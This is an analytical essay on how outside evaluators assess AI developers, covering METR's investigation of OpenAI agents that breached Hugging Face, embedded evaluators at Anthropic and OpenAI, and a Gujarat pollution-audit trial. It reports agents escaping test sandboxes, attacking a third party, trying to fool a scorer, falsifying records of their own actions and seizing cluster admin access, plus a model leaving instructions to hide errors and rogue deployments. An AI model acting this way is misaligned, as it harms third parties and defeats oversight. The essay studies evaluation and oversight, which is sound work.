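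OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Both concerns are legitimate, since an assessor may see trade secrets or misunderstand what it sees. But accuracy can be hard to separate from interpretation. If an assessor writes that a test was too weak to rule out a danger, a developer that disagrees can call the statement inaccurate.

OpenAI seems to have used its power sparingly with METR. Sato, who answered readers' questions on LessWrong about the 2025 GPT-5 evaluation, listed the redactions. They covered details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. None affected METR's conclusions.

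A developer's right to block publication can affect a report even if the developer never uses it, because an evaluator may leave out a sentence that it expects the developer's lawyers to reject. METR's assurance about GPT-5.6 Sol covers changes made in response to OpenAI's review. It would be hard for anyone, including METR, to say what the first draft would have contained if METR had not expected a review.

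### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were responsible and announced this the next day.

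On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names three investigators: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. They originally had two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They did some of the writing elsewhere between visits.

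OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts the investigators reviewed were from 7 July or later. The investigators had seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did, why they did it, whether they hid it, how they worked together, and whether the hacking test itself contributed. The first six resembled questions METR had proposed for such investigations the day before the agreement, and OpenAI asked for the seventh.

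OpenAI asked a fair question, and the answer was useful. The test's creators estimated that about 30–40% of the target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat. But the question also directed attention to a flaw in a test that other people had designed, while OpenAI's own safeguards were out of scope.

The agreement also excluded the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's response and planned remedies. It left out three other questions METR had proposed: how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The investigators could therefore report in detail on what the agents had done but say little about what OpenAI's staff had done or failed to do.

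The dates also excluded the message boards that agents had used since May and a later attack in which agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI described these events itself. It disclosed in its technical report that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. This embarrassing admission counts against the idea that OpenAI chose the dates simply to hide its mistakes. OpenAI also hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. But METR and Redwood did not see the technical report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their job.

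OpenAI let the investigators describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. Their private report included more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited them to 30 in the public report, so they paraphrased the others. It also removed some information about how it had trained and used the main model involved. As a partial safeguard, the investigators stated at the front of the report that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the text noted it.

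METR accepted about $400,000 worth of free model use from OpenAI to analyse the transcripts, equivalent to less than 1% of the funding it had raised in the preceding months. OpenAI's more important contribution was access to the transcripts and to nine of its researchers, whom the investigators questioned in some depth. OpenAI also supplied a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that had at first interfered with the analysis.

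### How the investigators got more data

The investigators began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They asked for more and received about 200 others during the first visit, along with a fuller copy of the message board. In their first draft they wrote that they couldn't draw confident conclusions, partly because they didn't know how complete the data was.

On 3 August METR sent OpenAI an optional proposal for broader datasets. METR also offered to continue with the data it had, as long as it could describe the data's limitations. OpenAI chose to continue because collecting everything would take much longer.

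During the second visit, the investigators checked how much was missing from their transcripts by trying to trace 100 random messages from the board to the agents that had written them. Of the 15 messages that concerned the attack on Hugging Face, they could trace only three. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and found that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back and provided nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had.

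This time they traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that had produced them, and another six to an agent in the set. If the transcripts had covered only 95% of the messages, the chance of finding at most one missing would have been

0.95<sup>100</sup> + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95<sup>99</sup> ≈ 0.04,

or about 4%. The result supports the investigators' view that they had nearly all the agents that used the board, though parts of many transcripts were still missing.

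The investigators learned only on their third visit, from the larger dataset, that some agents had successfully falsified records of their own actions. They found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the examples they saw were small tests.

The investigators could not compel OpenAI to provide data, but they could say publicly that their data was incomplete. It would have been awkward for OpenAI if they had reported receiving less than a third of the relevant activity. OpenAI may also have wanted a better report because it was still trying to understand the incident. It released much more than it had first offered, and both sides learned from the investigators' check how much was missing.

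The investigators never got to run the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had withdrawn the model from its own researchers too. The investigators also couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each dataset.

### Concern about the next invitation

METR acknowledged in a footnote that its relationship with OpenAI affected the report. It said that its work relies on strong relationships with companies and that it did not want to discourage them from sharing information about serious incidents. METR said these considerations "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but that it stood by its substantive claims and conclusions.

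Evaluators rarely acknowledge, as METR did here, that dependence on access affects their own work. METR's concern for future access was not purely selfish, since the public would also lose if developers stopped inviting investigators. But such a concern can soften a report whatever the motive, and readers can't tell which passages METR would otherwise have written differently.

METR said that OpenAI's review of the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation had not led it to change the tone, but in the Hugging Face report it said it had made corrections and changed structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. Many such edits improve a report, and OpenAI's staff understood the systems better than METR's visiting staff did. But emphasis matters in a 91-page document because few people will read all of it.

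METR's confidence in its conclusions deserves some weight, because its staff knew about the pressure and had a reputation to protect. But it can't settle the matter, because in Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's experiments, advisers who tried to be accurate still badly underestimated how far their role had affected their judgement. METR's disclosure at least lets readers allow for this possible bias. A less candid evaluator could have accepted the same terms and left the footnote out.

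### Criticism from Congress

On 2 September, Representative Greg Casar (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that giving "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access is not public release". He objected to the limited dates and asked again for information that OpenAI had not provided, including how often its models had gained unauthorised internet access. According to a letter to Altman from Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026), The New York Times reported on 3 September that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the inquiry, provided data on only one week and limited other access. The official period was longer than a week, but the one-week figure fits the transcripts that the investigators mostly used.

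Blumenthal asked whether OpenAI had refused any of the investigators' requests. According to METR's timeline, which partly answers the question, OpenAI initially passed over the broader datasets the investigators proposed, then supplied most of what they wanted. But an agreement that excludes a subject in advance makes refusals less likely, because investigators have less reason to ask for records on it.

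Senator Josh Hawley opened a separate inquiry and complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He was referring to OpenAI's own report. METR's assurance about redactions covers only its report with Redwood, so the two statements don't conflict.

Later discoveries made the narrow scope look more serious. Blumenthal's letter describes nearly 20,000 posts that researchers had found on an abandoned German website, written by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that the activity had spread further. Mowshowitz wrote in *What Also Happened* that OpenAI eventually notified dozens of third parties about misbehaviour by its models, and called the METR investigation "localized and incomplete". These cases bear on whether the attack was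 part of a broader pattern, a question the agreement had excluded. The researchers who found the German posts could publish without OpenAI's approval because the evidence was on a public website.

The main reply to the critics is that there would probably have been no outside investigation otherwise. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* points out that OpenAI did not have to release this much detail and describes the researchers' access as a further voluntary step. OpenAI gave them access while its own inquiry was still under way and its staff were unusually busy. METR called the exercise an "excellent precedent". If critics punish the first company to open its records, other companies may decide not to do the same.

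A limited investigation could still do harm if it made people think it had covered everything. OpenAI accurately described the work as an independent investigation of "model alignment issues", but few readers would infer from that phrase that the company's safeguards and response were out of scope. In this case, though, the report led to more scrutiny. Casar used its figures in his letter. Blumenthal cited its findings when he called for mandatory independent audits, and he could also cite its limits because METR had published the terms of the investigation.

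### What the investigation established

The investigators found that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how to fool the automated scorer for their hacking test. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed that the scorer would reject answers obtained in the wrong way. This finding corrected a widespread belief, reported by Platformer and others, that the agents wanted to steal the answers. In its own account, published the same day as the investigators' findings, OpenAI still listed looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the attack, but acknowledged that many agents kept attacking after they had the answers.

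Several other findings were uncomfortable for OpenAI. The investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and no agent alerted one. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. A report designed to please OpenAI would probably have given these findings less emphasis.

The evidence is stronger for the number of agents and messages than for the agents' motives and deception. The investigators could check the numbers against two large sets of records, which their sampling showed were nearly complete. Their conclusions about motives and deception depended much more on AI analysis, because there were over a thousand very long transcripts, too many for three people to read in the time available. For this analysis, they mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack.

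That model made mistakes, which the investigators were sometimes slow to notice, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. The investigators said they could not rule out that the model had lied to them. With more time, they could have checked more of its work by hand, so the short visits affected the quality of the findings as well as their number.

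Excluding those dates also weakened the evidence for the dates that remained. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to a cluster that ran the software containing it. The agents could have altered or deleted earlier messages. The investigators thought this unlikely, but they had no transcripts from those last days to check.

Cotra, one of the joint report's three investigators, was much blunter in her own newsletter than in the report. Platformer quotes her view that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Anyone who read only the report would have missed how alarmed she was. The difference doesn't prove that OpenAI's review had restrained her, because the report answered seven factual questions and a forecast would have been out of place there.

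## Evaluators placed inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack only visited OpenAI. By November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both agreed to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer's offices or systems for a period. METR has the deepest access of any of them, which it got at Anthropic after reviewing the company's risk reports for a year.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

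In a review of this kind, the developer writes an argument that some risk is low, and the reviewer judges whether the evidence supports it. Anthropic first tried this in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) concluded that there was a very low, but not fully negligible, risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that substantially contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with a review by two of its own staff and another by METR. METR (2025) drew on internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

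In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but considered several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. One concern was evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested and may behave differently. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. Anthropic had given METR the unredacted report, so METR could also judge whether the company's stated reasons for its redactions were sound.

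METR's review in May was much more critical. It covered the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, where Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR concluded that the section did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. People also judge AI's effect on their work poorly, as METR's 2025 trial with programmers showed. METR added that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating all of it.

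Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which can matter in a small survey. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company asks 20 randomly chosen researchers whether a model could replace a junior colleague, and none says yes. The share of all its researchers who would say yes could still be as high as 14%, because at that share a random sample of 20 would include none of them about 5% of the time (0.86<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.05). If one of the 20 never answered but would have said yes, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 22%.

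METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating research in any key field. In March, too, METR had been more confident because the model was already in public use. Evidence from after release is reasonable for judging a model already on sale, but nobody could have used it to decide whether to release the model.

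Anthropic planned to revise the section in response, and METR published a second review that took the expected changes into account. METR recommended that people also read the first review, which judged the section as Anthropic had originally submitted it. If METR had published only the second review, readers would not have known how weak the original argument was. The section also relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and survey data that the public couldn't see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* gives no opinion on whether Anthropic was right to withhold them.

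Anthropic published its next risk report in August. According to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also rated the risk from automated research as low, but less confidently, because its models now scored too high on the best tests for the results to be informative. METR published its review of the misalignment section on 20 October and of the automated research section on 5 November, about 10 and 12 weeks after the report.

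In the August report, Anthropic disclosed that it had missed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a filter meant to catch dangerous requests. It also revised its earlier assessment of some chemical and biological risks to be less favourable. A reviewer who checks the company's reasoning is unlikely to find such a mistake, because the company believes its own description of the filter. An evaluator with access to the filter's records would be more likely to find it.

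### Four developers in one report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might deliberately cause harm. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), and to some non-public information.

METR wrote a private report for each company before the public one. Each company could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed publicly, but had no editorial control, according to METR's posts in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. A company could therefore stop METR from describing a particular incident, but not from publishing the conclusion METR drew from it. METR stated that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted it. The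 terms were worse a month later for METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, when OpenAI could legally have blocked some conclusions.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises its conclusion that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months, and the attack on Hugging Face followed in July.

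Some of the evidence still depended on what the companies told METR. For example, METR thought people could probably catch misbehaviour by reading the models' reasoning, partly because the companies said they had not deliberately trained that reasoning to look legible. Checking this claim would require access to the training.

Working with four companies at once may also make an evaluator harder to pressure. If one company had withdrawn over an unwelcome finding, its absence would have been obvious in a report that named its three rivals. METR considers regular assessments of a whole company more promising than reviews of a single model at launch. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise, covering August to October 2026.

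### Employee-level access at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies, with the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that such evaluators should have "editorial independence". However, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that both companies were still privately seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed. Anthropic said that account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

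The companies feared that embedded staff could take secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The fear has some basis, because METR works with competing developers and has had security problems. In August, METR disclosed two incidents from earlier in the year. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other they probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information.

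More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter asking for evaluators to have independent control of their findings, broad access to developers and protection from retaliation.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR may publicly question the redactions without revealing what Anthropic removed.

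According to the Argentine news site Infobae, Anthropic's employees may share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged information and details of the models' architecture. They therefore have a clearer idea of what they may share than OpenAI's staff had after the dismissals.

The exception for architecture could matter. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR used information about the models' architecture to conclude that they could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. If the models could do so, people monitoring the written reasoning might miss a plan. Anthropic has good commercial reasons to protect its designs. It could answer a specific question like this without revealing the rest, but METR would then have to take its word for the answer.

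METR is in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing for evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute in public. The top tier adds employee-like access. Anthropic has said that evaluators of frontier models need expertise, independence, sufficient access and the freedom to publish. Its lowest tier does not meet the last of these conditions.

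Anthropic says it reserves the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while they learn how its models work and establish a relationship with the company. Newcomers may well make mistakes that the company can correct, but the probation also creates access dependence. SecureBio, which is in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report, after which Anthropic will consider giving it more access and publication rights.

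### OpenAI's four pilots

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for what it called a first phase of embedded assessments. thezvi quotes much of what OpenAI and Apollo published about the terms.

Apollo has the most detailed agreement. Six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months, testing four claims about whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, which Apollo calls subversion:

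- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
- Strong tests do not elicit subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date. It can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed. Transluce will check the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training.

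Goodfire's assignment is closer to consulting, since its researchers will study the inner workings of models during training mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers make improvements. thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator that might sell itself to the company it examines has an unusually strong reason to stay on good terms with it, although Goodfire's refusal suggests that it values its independence.

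| Evaluator | Chosen by | Scope | Duration | Access | Right to publish | Redaction right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices | Not announced | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessment teams, with three exceptions | Yes, without approval | Narrow categories; METR may dispute redactions publicly |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | One chapter of the August report | Not announced | Limited | Only with Anthropic's approval | Covered by the approval right |
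| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Four claims about subversion | Four months | Agreed models, periods and staff | Two reports | Confidential information, including supporting evidence |
| METR | OpenAI | One reinforcement-learning run | Not announced | Model versions and records from that run | Yes, after redaction | Confidential information |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Alignment tests after training | Six weeks | Selected models, tests, documents and researchers | Nothing on internal-only models | Confidential information |
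| Goodfire | OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training | Not announced | Model internals | Selected lessons and findings | Confidential information |

Both developers chose their own evaluators. OpenAI pays Apollo and Goodfire but not METR or Transluce, which may accept free computing or model use, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so just because the information is unfavourable.

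The board's Safety and Security Committee will see full reports from the assessors and can talk to them directly. This is an improvement because, if an executive played down a finding, the committee could still hear about it from the assessors.

### Using what employees say

Apollo can't publish information from its conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits the conclusions.

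Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo researcher that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks in July. Apollo would look for logs that show the gap. If the logs fell outside the agreed period, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI gave one, Apollo could publish the fact and attribute it to OpenAI. If OpenAI refused, readers would learn that the company had declined to confirm something relevant to monitoring, but probably not what it was.

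The rule has some merit. Employees misremember things, or repeat rumours about projects they don't work on, so a formal statement from the company is better evidence than a casual remark. A formal statement also commits OpenAI to an answer that would harm the company if it proved wrong. And because Apollo can report a refusal, OpenAI can't stay silent without attracting suspicion.

But a request for an attestation may reveal the source. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can speak only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, although it can suggest candidates. If only three authorised employees know about the monitoring system, the engineer can expect her managers to guess who mentioned it. After the dismissals in October, she might say nothing, and Apollo would have no refusal to report.

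Transluce can't share results about internal-only models with the public, a limit that is simpler and in one respect more troubling. If Transluce had examined OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.1 Astra, whose launch OpenAI cancelled, and found them too weak, the public might never have known. A careful developer is most likely to keep its most alarming models internal, so this limit could hide the worst results without anyone asking for a redaction. Transluce's conclusions can still reach the board's committee.

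### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

On 12 September, after Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give them "employee-like access". Several researchers say the pilots fall well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

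Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Another, Mikita Balesni, wrote that during his last week at the company he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He had asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all after Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer.

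Korbak and Balesni have a motive to judge OpenAI harshly, but Apollo's description of its terms supports much of their complaint. OpenAI's employees don't need permission to speak to each colleague.

OpenAI replied that the field has no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the list and can get formal statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

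OpenAI has legitimate reasons for limiting access. Slack messages can mix trade secrets, customers' information and details of security weaknesses, and sorting them would take a lot of work. The company may also have worried about litigation. ITPro reports that California sued it the same week over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control of its models, and lawyers for any company in that position would hesitate to let outsiders read years of internal conversations.

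But apart from the new lawsuit, these reasons also existed in September, and they haven't stopped Anthropic from offering much broader access, with a few exceptions. OpenAI said its pilots supported its commitments under the White House accord, a looser agreement that leading AI companies signed in late September. thezvi noticed that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's pledge and took this as a sign of retreat. The current pilots don't fulfil the pledge, but it had no deadline, so OpenAI could still honour it in a later phase.

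### Honest answers to narrow questions

A developer that sets the scope of an evaluation can influence its findings without influencing the evaluator or seeking out one likely to give a favorable answer. Because the developer chooses which questions are asked, even an honest evaluator may reassure it.

Suppose an outsider could examine 12 parts of a developer's work, 3 of them have serious problems, and an evaluator has time for 4. If the evaluator picks 4 at random, the chance of missing all 3 problems is

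(9 × 8 × 7 × 6) ÷ (12 × 11 × 10 × 9) ≈ 0.25.

If the developer knows where the problems are and picks the 4 parts itself, it can make sure the evaluator finds none. Even if it isn't trying to hide anything and just offers the parts that are best documented and easiest to share, the chance of missing every problem will probably be higher than 25%, because teams that keep good records are likely to be careful in other ways.

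Apollo will judge whether models have attempted subversion during internal use, but only for agreed models and periods. One clear attempt by those models would refute a claim that they made none, unless it happened outside the agreed period. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. This makes sense if larger runs produce more capable and dangerous models, but METR could learn little from it about a problem that arose only in a smaller run.

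thezvi objects that none of the pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The closest is a follow-up assessment of about eight weeks that OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out in early 2027. It would include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

Anthropic's reports show the same effect on a smaller scale. METR reviewed the August report's sections on misalignment and automated research, and SecureBio reviewed the chapter on chemical and biological weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi finds it odd that Anthropic left hacking out of the core threats, but acknowledges the argument that hacking alone might not be catastrophic enough. A reviewer assigned to one chapter has no obvious place to say that another is missing. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from its management, could have requested an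 external review of the report but had not done so.

A narrow scope also lets evaluators give a definite answer to a precise question, whereas a broad review by a small team may produce only general impressions. Apollo Research's *About Apollo* links to the company's proposal for embedded evaluations, which recommends that evaluators assess specific claims and report on them publicly. Apollo's four claims are quite demanding because they cover training and internal use as well as the finished model.

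Apollo Research had called for this wider view before the pilot, arguing that testing only the final version of a model can't rule out scheming. If a developer notices deception during training and penalises it, the model might become honest or might learn to deceive more carefully, and either version could pass the final tests. An evaluator who can study intermediate versions, the rewards they received and the developer's response to warning signs is more likely to tell which happened. OpenAI found that during training GPT-5.6 Sol had begun leaving instructions telling its successors to hide errors from users. A tester who received only the finished model could easily have missed this.

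Differences in scope also make developers hard to compare. METR can see much more at Anthropic than at OpenAI, so it may find more problems at Anthropic even if both companies are equally safe. A customer or journalist who counted the findings would penalise the more open company, which would give other developers a reason to keep their evaluators' assignments small.

Evaluators can reduce this risk by publishing what they asked to examine and what the developer refused. Apollo's two reports will list questions Apollo couldn't assess, and OpenAI has already disclosed in a footnote that METR wanted a broader assignment.

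### Can six people cover a developer?

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He argued that evaluators with employee-level access get as much material as employees do, including risk reviews, training documents and incident reports, and also have to design their own tests. He thought they would spend most of their capacity keeping up, but John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called Anthropic's decision the best news he had seen all week.

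Six people can learn a lot about common problems by sampling. Suppose a developer has 10,000 records of its agents' work and 100 of them show an agent deceiving its user. An evaluator who reads 300 records at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 100. If only 5 records show deception, the chance falls to 14%, and the evaluator would have to read about 4,500 records to bring it back to 95%. Severe incidents may well be that rare. These figures hold only if the developer has supplied all of its records and the evaluator recognises deception when reading about it.

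AI can read far more records than people can, but people still have to check its analysis, as the Hugging Face investigation showed. Monitoring systems can also direct evaluators to suspicious records, but only for the kinds of misbehaviour the systems can detect.

Conversations with employees are the other way to find rare problems, because an engineer who saw something strange can quickly point to the right record. Von Arx similarly says that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. A small team needs this help more than a large one, so OpenAI's list of authorised staff may limit Apollo more than the size of its team does. METR's six people at Anthropic can hear from far more of the company.

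Anthropic compared METR's role to that of bank examiners, whom regulators station permanently inside the largest banks. Six people is also few by that standard. Krell pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Those examiners work for a regulator that the bank can't replace, whereas METR is at Anthropic by agreement with the company.

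Rotation matters because people who share an office for months come to like and trust one another. An evaluator with a desk at Anthropic will have many occasions to make the small concessions that Moore, Tetlock and colleagues warned about in auditing. METR staff who have never worked there could notice these concessions more easily. But Anthropic's agreement keeps the rest of METR's staff out of the six employees' work to protect confidential information, so the people best placed to challenge the six employees' judgement can't see all the evidence behind it.

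## The Gujarat experiment on pollution auditors

METR works inside Anthropic, and Apollo Research works inside OpenAI, because those companies invited them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists and the pollution regulator ran a randomised trial of a different arrangement, in which factories could not choose or pay their auditors.

### The old system

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat created India's first system of third-party environmental audits, because government inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. Factories likely to pollute heavily had to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, took air and water samples, and sent a report to the factory and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

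The rules included safeguards. Auditors needed a certificate from the board. They had to renew it every two years and could lose it for filing false reports. An auditing firm could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row. A factory that submitted no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

Even so, hardly anyone believed the audits. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although taking and analysing the samples at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors would supply a report for 10,000. At those prices, auditors were probably inventing some of the readings. The board thought the reports useless and barely reviewed them. Factory owners had gone to court to abolish the audits, arguing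 that the board never acted on them.

### What the trial changed

The trial ran in 2009 and 2010 and covered 473 small and medium-sized factories, most of them in textiles, around Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly placed 233 in a new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system had four elements:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers allotted auditors to factories by lot, and each factory had to use the one it got.
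- **Pooled payment.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per factory from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- **Repeat measurements.** Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days after the auditor.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, auditors' fees depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per factory, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Average pay stayed at 45,000.

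Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took measurements at a sample of factories in the old system, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare both groups of auditors' reports with independent measurements, which studies of credit ratings can't do until bonds default.

### False reports

The table shows the share of readings within the legal limit across all pollutants. The percentages are approximate because they come from the researchers' regression estimates.

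| | Auditors' readings within the limit | Repeat readings within the limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

Under the old system, auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the legal limit. For particulates (fine solid particles in the air), 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit. Only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range, and 59% were over the limit, so it is unlikely that the cluster came from factories aiming for that range to save money on pollution control. Auditors apparently preferred to report numbers that were legal but not good enough to attract attention.

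Factories knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their filters harder that day, so some of the gap may reflect honest readings taken when emissions were lower than usual. But this can't easily explain the clustering. Factories in the new system also knew the dates, yet the gap almost disappeared there.

Some false reporting continued under the new system, where 39% of auditors' particulate readings fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

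In the second year, 15 auditing firms worked under both systems at once. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a pollutant was within the limit at factories assigned to them than at factories that had hired them. Because the same firms did both kinds of audit, replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones can't explain the difference.

A few auditors were accurate even when factories hired them. *What Does Reputation Buy?*, a 2013 companion paper by the same researchers, examined 17 auditing firms under the old system. Their reports ranged from unbiased to heavily understated. The accurate firms seemed to earn more, perhaps because clean factories hired them to convince the regulator, but with so few firms the estimate is imprecise. Reputation may have kept some honest auditors in business, but it didn't make auditing reliable overall.

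### Actual pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at factories in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at those under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the economists' research network, reports an overall reduction of 28%.

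The size of the fall in pollution depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations but remained statistically significant. They had good reason to think the extreme readings were genuine, because those factories had a record of violations.

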